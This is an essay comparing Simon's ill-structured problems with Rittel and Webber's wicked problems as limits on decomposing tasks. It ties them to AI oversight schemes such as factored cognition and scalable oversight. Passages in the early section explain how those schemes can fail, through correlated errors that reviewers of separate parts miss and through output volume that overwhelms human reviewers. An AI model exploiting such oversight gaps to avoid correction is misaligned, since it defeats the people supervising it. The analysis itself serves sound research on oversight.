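# Ill-structured and wicked problems as obstacles to breaking a task into parts

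## What breaking a problem into parts requires

Decomposition means dividing a problem into subproblems that workers can take up separately and whose answers can then be combined. Most offices and most software depend on it. Since the 1960s, however, writers on design, planning and artificial intelligence have described problems that seem to resist it, because nobody can fully state them before the work begins and because their parts change as people solve them. Herbert Simon, who studied human and machine problem solving at Carnegie-Mellon University, called such problems ill-structured and argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that familiar methods can still deal with them. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, professors of design and of city planning at Berkeley, called the problems of social policy "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) and argued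 that the search for a scientific basis for dealing with them was bound to fail. The disagreement now matters in practice because several proposals for supervising AI systems depend on dividing a task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

### A sum and a house

Suppose an office has to add 1,000 figures. The manager splits them into ten batches of 100, gives each batch to a different clerk and adds up the ten subtotals. She gets the same total as a single clerk would, because grouping the terms differently does not change their sum. The clerks do not need to talk to one another or know what the figures are for. If one clerk corrects a mistake and her subtotal rises by 40, the total rises by 40 and the other nine subtotals stay the same. The manager can check a batch by asking a second clerk to add it in reverse order, which takes a few minutes.

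A couple with two teenage children and a grandmother want to build a house but have not agreed what it should be like. One parent wants a workshop, the other wants to keep the money for university fees, and the grandmother has not decided whether she will live there. They can still divide the job into parts such as floor plan, structure, kitchen and heating, and give each to a specialist. The kitchen designer finishes first. Then the grandmother decides to move in, and the ground floor needs a bedroom, which takes the kitchen's south wall and makes the kitchen design unusable. When the parents see the new drawings, they discover that they dislike open-plan rooms, which neither had known before. The family members judge the design differently, and they have enough money to build only once.

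Disagreement makes a problem harder to break into parts, but a problem can be hard to divide even without it. Simon also used the design of a house as an example, with a single client and no family dispute. He observed that everything the client tells the architect still leaves the goals of the design "quite incompletely specified". He also noted that later work is apt to disturb or undo the solutions to particular subproblems, as the architect notices new aspects of the house.

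### Four requirements

Comparing the two jobs suggests that decomposition needs four things. The list is this report's own arrangement, not one taken from the works discussed here.

1. A statement in advance: someone can state the task, including what would count as solving it, before anyone solves it.
2. Parts that stay solved: an answer to one part survives the solving of the others.
3. An accepted test: there is a test of the parts, and of the whole, that the people concerned accept.
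4. Affordable retries: the workers can repeat a failed attempt at a cost they can bear.

The sum meets all four requirements, and the undecided family's house meets none of them fully. Much ordinary work meets only some. The judges of a poetry competition can read the entries separately and reread them freely, but they have no test that every poet will accept. Engineers who land a probe on another planet know exactly what counts as success, but they lose the probe if the attempt fails. When ten translators divide a novel by chapter, the one working on chapter nine may find that a character's nickname is a pun, and everyone who has already translated the nickname then has to revise it.

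Parts of a problem can depend on one another and still stay solved. A plumber cannot plan the pipes until the architect has placed the bathroom, but this only means that the jobs have an order. Dependence causes trouble when later work forces changes to earlier work. If the pipes turn out not to reach, the bathroom has to move, and so does the room beside it. One such revision is a nuisance, but if every revision sets off another, it would have been better to have one person plan the whole house.

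When people can try several designs, they can also manage without first stating what they want. They can often say what is wrong with something in front of them, so a family that can afford several cardboard models may find out its wishes by rejecting models. Simon says that architects build models partly because a model reveals relations among the parts that the plans did not show. He adds that models predict the real building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often had leaks that he did not intend.

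### Why overseers want divisible tasks

Factored cognition means answering a hard question through many small pieces of work, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Overseers want tasks to be divisible because a person may be able to check small pieces even when they cannot check the whole.

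Ought, the research organisation behind *Factored Cognition*, gives an example in *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019). Somebody wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One expert advises against surgery because of the risk of complications, while another recommends it because it will pay for itself over ten years. The asker cannot tell which expert deserves the reward. But if the question is only which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, and one expert answers "appearance, cost, risk of complications" while another answers "fraud, cancer risk", the asker can read the posts and see who is right. Ought hopes to connect the big question to small ones like this through layers of subquestions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) similarly suggests dividing the task of checking an AI-written summary of 1,000 people's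 opinions until a human can reliably oversee each piece.

Ought distinguishes closed tasks, such as winning a game of Go, from open-ended ones, such as designing a great board game, where working out what success means is a large part of the job. Overseers most need help with open-ended tasks, but those tasks are hard to state in advance.

Combining the parts can go wrong too, even if each part is sound. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that research whether the next AI system is safe. Much of this research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, and human judgement is systematically flawed on some of them. One of the two leading remedies they identify is scalable oversight, which can involve dividing a task into subtasks that are easier to supervise. They doubt that existing schemes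 will work, because those schemes have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related. Suppose three experiments each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly indicating that a system is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If the errors nearly always come from the same mistaken assumption, it is close to one in ten. A reviewer who examines each experiment separately may find nothing wrong, so an accepted test has to cover the whole as well as the parts.

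The quantity of work is a separate difficulty. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Dividing work into parts helps a person judge what is too hard to judge whole, but does much less for someone who could judge any single part and has time for only a few. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case so far in which a leading AI laboratory uses a scalable oversight scheme in production.

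### Problem space, move and test

Simon's terms make the requirements more exact. A problem space is the set of states a solver can consider, together with the moves, or single steps, that lead from one state to another. A test determines whether a state is a solution. For the clerk with her batch, a state consists of a running total and a mark showing how far down the column she is. Her only move is to add the next figure and shift the mark. Her test is whether the mark has reached the bottom and a second count agrees.

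Puzzles also have spaces of this kind. In one that Simon mentions, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The near bank can have zero to three missionaries and zero to three cannibals, and the boat can be on either side, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 conceivable states, some of which break the rules. A move is one crossing. A solver may also consider moves that the rules forbid, or work backwards from the far bank, so Simon separates legal moves from the wider class of moves that a solver can consider.

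No such count is possible for the house. Simon began to list what its problem space would have to include, such as geodesic domes, A-frames, Vermont marble, ice and camel hides, along with the different orders in which an architect might take up the work. He concluded that any list of reasonable length would leave room for new alternatives to turn up later. A well-structured problem, in his sense, has a definite test for proposed solutions and a problem space that can be set out in advance with practicable effort. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features. Simon gave six criteria in all, and treated the difference as a matter of degree that depends on who is solving the problem and with what resources.

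A manager who divides a job before it starts in effect divides its problem space. She can do this with the column because she knows every move any clerk will make. But when the family's architect assigns the kitchen to someone, he is guessing which later decisions will affect it.

### The composer and the seminar

The idea of an ill-structured problem grew out of the idea of a well-defined one. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called a problem well-defined if it comes with a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable, but he did not define the opposite. Walter Reitman, a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wrote about what he called "ill defined problems" in a 1964 paper and in his book *Cognition and Thought* (1965). Simon credits him with the first extensive discussion of them.

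Reitman's best-known case was the writing of a fugue, a piece in which one melody keeps returning in imitation against other melodies. Bell (2020), in *On fugues and functionalism*, recounts that Reitman and the Chilean pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud at the piano as he wrote one. The work took at least five sessions, and the transcript runs to 150 pages. The composer had one main constraint at the outset, that the result be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint, meaning one whose specification is incomplete. The other constraints arose as the composer worked. Early on he tried a countermelody with an enlarged syncopation and dropped it at once because it repeated a theme he had chosen a little earlier, though no instruction forbade this. Reitman called this growth of conditions "constraint proliferation", and he found further instances in the composer's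 remarks about writing "pianistically", which nobody had required either.

The evidence comes from one composer, who complained that having to speak made it hard to think freely, so the transcript may not show how he worked when alone. But it does show where dividing the task is difficult. A fugue has recognisable parts, and Reitman divided it into exposition, development and conclusion, and the exposition into thematic material and countermaterial. Anyone could have written that outline on the first day, but a second musician given the countermelody as a separate job could not have known what to avoid until the theme existed, and would have had to start again if the theme changed.

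Reitman had hoped to describe the composer's behaviour with the General Problem Solver, a program by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw that worked on problems with a stated goal and stated moves. He decided that the program's early versions could not handle important parts of that behaviour, and he built a different model, Argus, in which unexpected ideas could interrupt work on a problem. Simon later followed Reitman's analysis of the fugue closely but was more optimistic about the older kind of program.

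The term "wicked" came from Berkeley. In December 1967, the journal *Management Science* published *Wicked Problems* (1967), an editorial by the systems theorist C. West Churchman. It reported that Rittel had proposed the term at a recent seminar to describe ill-formulated problems of social systems with many clients and conflicting values. Rittel and Webber's 1973 paper contrasted these with the "tame" problems that science had developed to handle. Reitman's composer could settle each open constraint by deciding what he liked. A city planner who does the same will face objections from residents who would have settled it differently, so the lack of an accepted test matters more in planning than in composing.

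### Hard, large and ill-structured

A problem can be hard, large or ill-structured, and none of these implies another, though readers often confuse them. Adding a column of ten million figures is a large task, but any patient person can do it. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may be beyond any published method on an ordinary computer, yet the task can be stated in one sentence and the answer checked with a single multiplication. Deciding what to cook for friends is ill-structured, since nobody can list every possible dish or say exactly what would make the evening a success, and most people decide in a few minutes. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a teaching resource, lists both calculating a rocket's trajectory and converting units as well-structured problems, although many people who can convert units cannot calculate a trajectory.

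Some formal accounts distinguish ill-structured problems less clearly from difficult or large ones. Lynch, Ashley, Pinkwart and colleagues (2009), in *Concepts, structures, and goals*, call a problem ill-defined when its essential concepts, relations or criteria are unspecified, open-textured or intractable, so that the solver has to recharacterise them. "Intractable" makes difficulty part of the definition, but only where it forces the solver to restate the problem. Simon goes further and suggests that ill-structured and well-structured problems may differ only in the size of the knowledge base, meaning the stock of information that might turn out to matter. The size of the knowledge base is separate from the length of the job. A clerk needs no more knowledge for the ten-millionth figure than for the first, whereas an architect designing one small house may need, at any moment, something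 he learned twenty years ago.

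## Simon's view that structure appears one part at a time

An architect may need anything he has ever learned, so he cannot set out his whole problem before he starts. Simon wrote his 1973 paper partly to explain how architects finish houses anyway. He complained that "ill-structured problem" was only a residual category, like "UFO", which covers whatever people see in the sky and cannot explain. He wanted to describe what such problems are like, and then to ask whether the methods of existing AI programs would work on them. Simon, who defended those programs, argued that ill-structured problems are nearly everywhere and that AI programs had been handling aspects of them for some fifteen years without anyone noticing.

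### Six criteria

Simon thought it impossible to define a well-structured problem formally. He collected the conditions that people had proposed at one time or another, and called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of them:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver may reach or consider on the way.
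3. The space can represent every legal move, and also every move that the solver might consider, legal or not.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the solver's model predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only practicable amounts of computation and search.

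Simon's argument depends mostly on the word "practicable", which he measures by the solver's computing power and patience. Each move and each test must fall within those limits, but a solution may still need so many of them that nobody ever finishes.

Any problem that a user could give to the General Problem Solver seems at first to qualify as well structured. The program needed a stated goal, a set of moves, a list of possible differences between states, and a table showing which moves reduce which difference. In the river puzzle, the difference might be the number of people still on the near bank, which a crossing with a full boat reduces. Simon then asked which problems really come in this form, and he chose two that look like the safest cases, proofs in formal logic and games of chess.

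### Theorems and chess

A program can check a finished proof line by line, and nothing in the outside world affects the result. Theorem proving is still hard to classify as well structured, because the solver may bring in other knowledge. A logician may stop manipulating formulas and reason about the formal language itself, work out a truth table, or borrow an idea from the proof of a different theorem. Some people would call a problem well structured only if all such resources are fixed in advance. Simon points out that, by this standard, a problem is ill structured whenever a new idea can lead the solver to restructure it. He thought the ingenuity needed to prove hard theorems generally consists in leaving the original problem space.

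Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, describes a puzzle that shows how an idea from outside the search space can make a long search unnecessary. The solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners, both red, are removed. A solver who considers only domino arrangements has to try them one after another, and even the full board has over 12 million. But each domino covers one red square and one black one, so 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 30 red and 32 black squares. The same idea works immediately on a board of any size.

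Simon concluded that chess is well structured in the small, while a player considers one move, and ill structured in the large, over a whole game. In principle every position has a best move, but no real player can compute it. A program therefore scores the possible moves, for instance by counting pieces and control of the centre, and looks for the one that scores highest. This is a well-structured problem, but it is not quite the problem of winning at chess, since the highest-scoring move may lose. The program also has to rely on predictions of the opponent's replies, which may be wrong. Because neither player can take a move back, the player has to work out again what the problem is as the game goes on.

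Roitblat classes chess as well structured because the whole position is visible and nothing depends on dice or on the physical pieces. He describes the game as its rules define it, while Simon describes it as a player with limited time encounters it. Checkers can also be seen in both ways. Reed (2015), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, recounts that in 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced a program that would never lose. The proof had taken hundreds of computers nearly two decades, because the pieces have some 500 billion billion possible arrangements. Reed counts checkers as well structured because its moves and its ending are clearly specified. If the goal is perfect play, though, nobody had a practical way to test a move definitively until Schaeffer's project ended, and two people with a board and no computer still have none.

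Simon concluded from these cases that problems start out ill-structured and become well structured only as somebody prepares them for a solver. He thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised. Even the clerk's column of figures fits this description, because someone has already decided which payments belong in it. If that decision was wrong, adding the figures carefully will not reveal the mistake.

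### From the house to the heating

Designing a house is well towards the ill-structured end of the scale, provided that the architect is trying to be creative rather than using a standard plan. In Simon's account, the client mentions the family's size or the number of rooms, and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. The more distinguished the architect, the less anyone expects the client to supply constraints. Most of the requirements must therefore come from the architect's own memory, reference books and the specialists he consults.

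In Simon's view, the structure of a design problem appears gradually. An architect designing a house recalls matters that he has to settle early, such as the character of the lot, the number of storeys and the type of frame, along with a rough order of work. He then breaks the house down as a grammarian breaks a sentence into subject and predicate, a comparison that Simon took from Reitman's analysis of the fugue. He divides the house into a general floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electrical systems.

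The architect doesn't need to recall what a heating system has to do until he reaches that part of the design. In Simon's example, it must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when the temperature outside is −5, and each square foot of sheathing loses *k* BTU of heat per hour for every degree of difference. If *k* is 0.1 and the sheathing covers 3,000 square feet, then at a difference of 75 degrees the house loses 0.1 × 3,000 × 75 = 22,500 BTU an hour through its sheathing, and the heating has to supply at least that much. The architect now has a definite test for the heating system and a short list of fuels and ways of distributing heat.

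Simon holds that the whole design proceeds through episodes like this one. At any moment the architect is working on a problem that may begin ill structured but "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one as he remembers more. As in chess, the small problems are well structured even though the whole is ill structured. Decomposition normally requires stating the task in advance, but the architect states it one part at a time, and he can state each part only when he reaches it. He has fully formulated the heating problem by the time he solves it, although nobody could have formulated the problem of designing the whole house on the first day.

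### Solving and evoking

Simon also drew a diagram of a machine that would work this way. Its central part is an "immediate problem space", which contains the current goals, constraints and specifications, along with the means of generating alternatives. Two processes take turns acting on this space. A problem solver, such as the General Problem Solver, searches for a solution within the space as it stands. A "noticing and evoking mechanism" looks for familiar features in the space and in external records such as models and drawings. When it recognises one, it retrieves related information from long-term memory and adds it to the space, or replaces something already there with it. It can interrupt the solver during a search.

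The evoking mechanism can consist of rules that pair a condition with an action. Simon illustrates this with a simplified chess program. One rule might be to consider moving the king if an enemy rook faces it along an open file. The program's memory may hold thousands of such rules, but a given position meets the conditions of only a few. Those rules and the moves they propose are the program's effective problem space for that turn. A second component evaluates the proposed moves by looking ahead. After the opponent replies, a third component updates the board, and different rules apply. The program's problem therefore changes for the same reason as the architect's.

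A robot in a real room also has to revise its problem as it works, but the new information comes from outside. Its internal picture leaves out most of the room, and its predictions about the effects of its actions are inexact. If it plans a route through a door and finds the door shut, it has to add the shut door to its picture and plan again. Simon refused to count Terry Winograd's well-known program, which moved toy blocks in a simulated world, as a robot in his sense, because it had a complete and accurate description of its blocks and never had to correct it.

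Simon argues that a problem would still appear to change even if all the relevant knowledge were gathered at the start. The solver takes in only a few items at a time, so it would have to search the whole collection at every step for the items it needed. To an outside observer, these shifts of attention would look like a changing problem. On this account, a problem appears ill structured because a processor that handles little at once has access to a very large store of information.

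### Fourteen departments and a battleship

To show that his description was realistic, Simon quoted a 1923 article by Sir Oswyn Murray on how the British Admiralty designed a new battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant first state in general terms the speed, range, armour and offensive power they want. The Director of Naval Construction then works out several provisional schemes, with forecasts of size and cost. He has to know enough about gunnery, torpedoes, signalling and many other subjects to be reasonably sure that the experts will later accept what he has provided for them. After the Sea Lords agree on the general lines, the constructors draw the ship's approximate shape, the Engineer-in-Chief's department helps arrange the shafts, propellers, bunkers and funnels, and the Director of Naval Ordnance helps position the guns and magazines. Once these three departments agree, the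 torpedo and electrical specialists join in, followed by those responsible for boats, anchors, wireless and navigation.

Eventually the drawings provisionally include everything. Murray writes that it then usually becomes clear that the requirements overlap and that the ship cannot have the best possible arrangement in every respect. He calls this the most difficult and interesting stage. The departments meet in round-table conferences and agree on the compromises that will least reduce the ship's value, and the completed design goes to the Board for approval. About fourteen departments help settle the final details.

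Simon treats the departments as a long-term memory distributed among experts, in which consulting a specialist takes the place of remembering. He was struck by how well structured each part appears, although the whole process meets none of his criteria. His evidence that the parts are well structured is thin. He relies on one official's orderly summary and asks the reader to imagine each group of experts working on a fairly well-structured task. He also allows that the more complex subproblems may be ill structured until somebody divides them further.

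Murray's account is better evidence about how the parts combine. The departments were competent and shared an employer, but their parts still did not fit when the departments first put them together. To make them fit, the departments needed a meeting where each could hear the others' claims, whereas a worker in factored cognition may see only one piece.

### What working part by part costs

Simon concedes that this approach has several drawbacks, which he says accompany every design process of this complexity. A designer who attends to one component at a time is likely to neglect the links between components. When he later undoes an earlier solution, he may have forgotten his reasons for it. Suppose the architect chooses a furnace and enlarges the windows a month later. Glass usually loses more heat than a wall, so the furnace may now be too small, but he will discover this only if something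 in the new drawing makes him think of the heating. A final inspection may also miss the fault, because the inspector can apply only the requirements that come to mind that day. A house can therefore pass its last inspection while violating a requirement that it met six months earlier, and other requirements may never have occurred to anyone.

The result also depends on the order of work. An architect who designs the façade before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms. Simon uses this to explain differences of style between architects. It also complicates decomposition, because whoever decides which part comes first influences the answer, perhaps without knowing it.

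Simon's remedies reduce these dangers without removing them. The designer can divide the work into parts that are as self-contained as possible, an idea for which he cites the architect Christopher Alexander. For example, one person might plan the kitchen and bathroom, which share a water tank, while someone else builds the garden wall. The designer can also decide early on matters that affect every part, such as the general style, so that later work has to respect those decisions. Professional training teaches designers to work in an order that brings up the major interactions between parts in time to deal with them. Large organisations are also protected by their specialists, such as a director of ordnance, who is unlikely to forget the guns.

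All of these remedies depend on experience with similar jobs. An architect knows which rooms share pipes because he has seen other houses. On a task unlike any done before, nobody knows which parts are nearly independent, and a decision fixed early for consistency may turn out to be a mistake.

### Whether a new kind of mechanism is needed

Simon saw no reason to suppose that ill-structured problems require a new kind of mechanism. He thought a problem solver and a retrieval system would be enough, and AI researchers already had some experience with both. His caution was warranted, because he had no working machine of the kind in his diagram. The chess program he wrote with Newell and Shaw in the 1950s had separate move generators for goals such as king safety, which were activated by features of the position. But programs of that period lacked the very large memory on which his account depends,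 and he admitted that building such a memory might bring unforeseen difficulties. He also set aside perception and most of language understanding, though he mentioned a program he had written with Hayes that turned simple written instructions into input for a problem solver.

Design researchers have objected that this leaves out the hardest part of the work. Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, argues that nothing in Simon's example of the house supports the claim that the architect's problem soon converts itself into a well-structured one. Dorst considers Simon's reasoning circular because it assumes that people can solve only well-structured problems, then concludes that any problem they solve must have become well structured. Even if designers do work in this way, the conversion is a major part of what they do, and Simon's term "noticing and evoking mechanism" names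 it without specifying how it works. Dorst adds that each designer interprets the problem from personal memory and builds later interpretations on earlier ones. Two designers may therefore go in completely different directions, which undermines the idea that there was one knowable problem at the start.

Simon could easily accept the point about interpretation, since he had already made structure depend on the solver and the result depend on the order of work. On the conversion, he could point to the heating, where a remembered temperature and a handbook coefficient produce a usable test. This reply is convincing where a handbook exists, but weaker for the parent who learned that she disliked open-plan rooms only when she saw the drawings. She may have had no such requirement in memory to evoke, and Simon's theory of how people retrieve requirements does not yet explain how they form new ones.

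Dorst's earlier conference paper, *The Problem of Design Problems*, divides a design problem into three parts. The designer can discover the hard requirements by gathering information. In matters of taste, the designer also supplies the standard of judgement. A large part of the problem falls between these two, and designers can interpret it only by making proposals and seeing what they imply. Dorst agrees that theories like Simon's describe the hard requirements very well. They can also handle taste without great difficulty if the designer already has settled preferences. The dispute is about the requirements that emerge from proposals. Dorst also describes the structure of a design problem as the pattern of connections between its subproblems. He doubts that anyone can establish this pattern objectively, because it probably depends on which solutions the designer is considering. If so,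 a manager cannot find the right division by studying the problem harder before work starts.

### Whether only the amount of knowledge differs

Dorst also criticizes Simon's logic, arguing that well-structured and ill-structured problems can differ even if it is hard to draw a line between them. This is right as a general point, since climbers prepare differently for hills and mountains even though no exact height separates the two. It is less fair as a criticism of Simon, because the conclusion that Dorst quotes joins two passages that are three pages apart in the original. Simon's claim that no new mechanism is needed rested mainly on his suggestion that the two kinds of problem may differ only in the size of the knowledge base, rather than on the vagueness of the boundary.

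A small puzzle in Reed's review tests that suggestion. Matches on a table spell out III = III + III, and the task is to make the statement true by moving one match. Laying the upright match of the plus sign flat solves it, giving III = III = III. People found problems of this type the hardest in the set until the experimenters told them that two equals signs were allowed, and then they solved them as easily as the rest. Reed considers the puzzle ill structured because it is unclear whether the move is legal. But the puzzle involves only thirteen matches and simple arithmetic, so a large base of relevant knowledge can hardly be what makes it ill structured.

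Simon might reply that the obstacle still came from memory, since people remembered what equations normally look like and treated this as a rule. In that case, recalling knowledge made the problem harder. Simon recognized this danger, writing that solvers tend to fit new information into the forms they already have, which helps to preserve existing formulations. Reed reports a similar effect in design. When experimenters showed people sample toys and asked them to invent a new one, people produced toys that resembled the samples, even when told to avoid this. An architect may likewise draw the wrong well-structured problem from memory.

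Reed, a psychologist who had worked with Simon in 1975, largely supports the older theory. He reviews four decades of research on puzzles, classroom exercises and design, and concludes that the same principles apply to all of them, but in different ways as problems become more ill structured. Subgoals are one example. In a river puzzle with five missionaries and five cannibals, people needed an average of 30 moves. Those who knew that they should first get three cannibals alone on the far bank, with the boat back on the near side, needed 20. The corresponding hint made no difference in the smaller puzzle with three of each, and in some other problems a subgoal slowed people down because they reached it and did not know what to do next. Dividing a design into modules resembles setting subgoals, except that designers return to earlier modules and develop them further.

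This evidence shows that concepts from puzzle research are useful well beyond puzzles, but not that they are sufficient, because Reed sorts the findings under headings such as search, analogy and stored knowledge, which would leave out any other kind of process. Dorst takes a possible example of such a process from the management scholar Armand Hatchuel. A group of friends meets on a Saturday night, and they may look for a good film in town or decide to have a party. They can find a film by comparing what is showing, but to have a party they must work out what sort of party it could be, find ways of learning what they need to know, and develop a way of making decisions together. Hatchuel concludes that design includes problem solving but cannot be reduced to it.

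The friends could draw ideas for the party from memory, as the architect does for a roof, and Simon's robot already learns from the results of its actions. The way the friends decide is harder to fit into Simon's account, because they have to settle how they will decide while they are deciding, whereas the Admiralty had its Board, departments and conferences before anyone proposed the ship. Reed ends with the related question of whether the social problems that Rittel and Webber described in 1973 are more difficult than any he reviewed.

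### Who does the structuring

Roitblat makes much the same observation as Simon, that somebody has to prepare a problem before a machine can work on it, and concludes that people deserve most of the credit for what AI systems achieve. He lists seventeen human contributions to the work of a generative AI model, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the choice of problems and the wording of the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, the adjustment of its parameters through gradient descent, a procedure that changes numbers step by step to reduce an error. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and argues that a system with this debt cannot have general intelligence.

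One of his examples is a family of visual puzzles named after Mikhail Bongard. The solver sees two sets of six drawings and has to name a feature that every drawing in one set has and every drawing in the other lacks. The feature can be any visual relation. In 2018 Sergii Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images he had built from 24 basic drawing units. He showed it five drawings from each set and let it choose which of two further drawings belonged with the left-hand set. The network performed passably, but Kharagorgiev had replaced an open question with a choice between two answers, and in Roitblat's view making that replacement took most of the intelligence.

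Simon knew an older form of this complaint, that the real problem solving is over once somebody has formulated the problem. He and Newell had answered that, if this were so, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first a problem, since the formulation would carry over to the others. Their answer shows that work remains after the structuring, but not that a machine can do the structuring. Simon granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem.

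A better reply is that architects also rely on other people's work. Teachers gave the architect his order of work, engineers compiled his handbooks, and specialists design some of his components, but people still say that he designed the house. Simon's theory is mainly concerned with whether the solver can put together the next local problem when it comes up. Roitblat's list does not settle this, because most of it concerns how people build and train a model. If a model receives a vague request and draws up its own subtasks, constraints and tests, it has done some structuring while it worked, which the list's single entry for gradient descent does not cover.

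Roitblat would answer that the model's success does not show how it did the task, and that it may only have paraphrased a breakdown people had written for similar tasks. The warning is fair, but on Simon's account an architect does much the same when he divides a house into floor plan and structure. Retrieving an old breakdown is the normal way to begin. The objection is stronger where no stored breakdown fits, as with the cut checkerboard before anyone had thought of counting colours. Simon would have the solver keep searching until some feature of the board evoked the idea, but he does not say what would make a feature evoke it.

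## Rittel and Webber's view that stating the problem depends on solving it

Simon's architect answers to one client, but Rittel and Webber wrote about officials who answer to a whole public, such as the planner who picks the route of a freeway. In their account, American professionals had done very well for a century with problems on which most people agreed, such as paving the streets, piping clean water into nearly every building, and putting schools and hospitals in nearly every district. By the late 1960s the same professions faced protests over highways, urban renewal and policing. Rittel and Webber thought that the relatively easy problems had run out, and that planners were wrong to treat the remaining ones the way scientists treat theirs.

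Rittel and Webber's examples of tame problems are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. In each case, it is clear what the task is and whether it has been done. They held that nearly all public policy issues, even adjusting a tax rate, lack both features. They wrote that society never solves such problems and at best re-solves them over and over.

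### Ten properties

Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. Nine of them each count against one of the four requirements for decomposition.

| What decomposition needs | Properties that stand in the way, with Rittel and Webber's numbers |
|---|---|
| A statement in advance | No definitive formulation (1); no complete list of solutions or permitted moves (6); many possible explanations, each pointing to a different remedy (9) |
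| Parts that stay solved | Every problem can be seen as a symptom of another (8) |
| An accepted test | No stopping rule (2); solutions are good or bad, not true or false (3); no immediate or final test (4) |
| Affordable retries | Every attempt has lasting effects (5); every problem is essentially unique (7) |
| None of the four | The planner has no right to be wrong (10) |

Some of the ten properties depend on others. Rittel and Webber derive the lack of a stopping rule partly from the lack of a definitive formulation, and they use uniqueness and the lack of experiments to argue that nobody can properly test an explanation. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the first property, which they spend the most effort on.

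### Poverty and the locked room

A planner who wants to state the problem of poverty has to ask what causes low income, since poverty means low income, at least in part. Perhaps the regional economy is weak, or workers lack skills. If they lack skills, the problem statement has to include the schools, and the planner then has to find out where in the schools the trouble lies. Somebody else may answer that poor physical or mental health keeps people poor, so the planner has to look at the health services instead. Rittel and Webber follow this branch further. If mental health services are deficient, the trouble may be a lack of community centres or, if the centres exist but treat people badly, the training of their staff.

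Each of these statements already contains a remedy. To say that the area lacks community centres is to propose building some, and to say that the staff are badly trained is to propose training them. Stating the problem and solving it are therefore not separate stages. A planner who had started with the schools would also have had no reason to ask how the centres train their therapists. Rittel and Webber conclude that fully describing the problem would require listing every conceivable solution in advance.

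In *On the Planning Crisis*, a lecture he gave in Karlsruhe in 1971, Rittel made the same point with the example of a company considering a new product. A manager writes the problem on a sheet of paper, hands it to a capable man and locks him in a room. The man soon comes out to ask what kind of product it is and which markets the company expects to sell it in. The manager could have foreseen those questions. But later the man decides that the product needs five machines of a certain type, and he has to know whether the ceilings on the third floor can carry them. Nobody would have asked about the ceilings without first choosing the machines. To write a complete brief, the manager would have had to think through all the possible solutions, and by then he would have no reason to delegate the problem.

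Rittel and Webber go too far when they call formulating a problem and solving it identical. A planner who has decided that the therapists lack training still has to settle which training they need, how long it should last and who will pay. Rittel and Webber half concede this when they remark that "improvement of mental health services" specifies a solution only trivially. But to rule out stating the problem in advance, they need just the weaker claim that some of the necessary questions come up only after somebody has partly committed to an answer. The example of the man in the locked room supports that claim well.

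The man is in a similar position to Simon's architect, who learns about the heating only when he gets to it. An engineer can tell the man what load the ceiling will bear, and he can then go back to work. A planner who asks why people are poor, however, may hear about schools from an educator and about clinics from a doctor, and has no handbook for deciding which of them to believe.

Rittel and Webber extend this point to street crime. People blame it on too few police, too many police, too many guns, inadequate laws or a lack of opportunity. Each explanation suggests a different policy, and there is no procedure for determining which is correct. Rittel and Webber think that in practice people choose the explanation that fits their intentions and the actions available to them.

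The possible measures are just as hard to list. A city might disarm its police, on the theory that criminals are less likely to shoot unarmed men, or it might repeal the laws against marijuana, which would reduce crime by changing what counts as crime. Simon also found it impossible to list everything an architect might build with, but an architect can consider an unusual material, such as camel hides, without anyone's approval. Rittel and Webber argue that whether a city can seriously consider disarming its police depends partly on how much the public trusts the planner.

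### Phases, models and underpasses

Textbooks of the time divided a planning project into phases. Rittel counted eight: understand the problem, gather information, analyse it, generate solutions, assess them, implement the best one, test it, and modify it if necessary. He granted that the approach behind them had made the NASA missions and the big defence systems possible. It also seems natural to divide the labour by phase, with one team for each.

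Suppose a city tries this with poverty. The first team studies the problem and reports that the schools are failing. The second team then collects examination results, the third analyses them, and the fourth proposes reforms to the curriculum. The first team has ruled out clinics before anybody has compared them with schools, though it was not supposed to choose a remedy. The city can avoid this by letting the fourth team send the first one back to work as often as it likes. But then the first team has not finished until the fourth has, and the phases no longer divide the job into parts that separate teams can complete in order.

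Rittel and Webber find the same difficulty in operations research, the use of mathematics to improve the running of organisations. The analyst defines a set of possible plans, removes those that break some constraint, and chooses a measure of how good a plan is. The remaining task is to find the allowed plan that scores highest on that measure. This search may be laborious, but it is tame, and the analyst can hand it to a colleague or a computer. Rittel and Webber argue that the wicked part is fixing the set of allowed plans and the measure, and that this is very likely more essential than the search.

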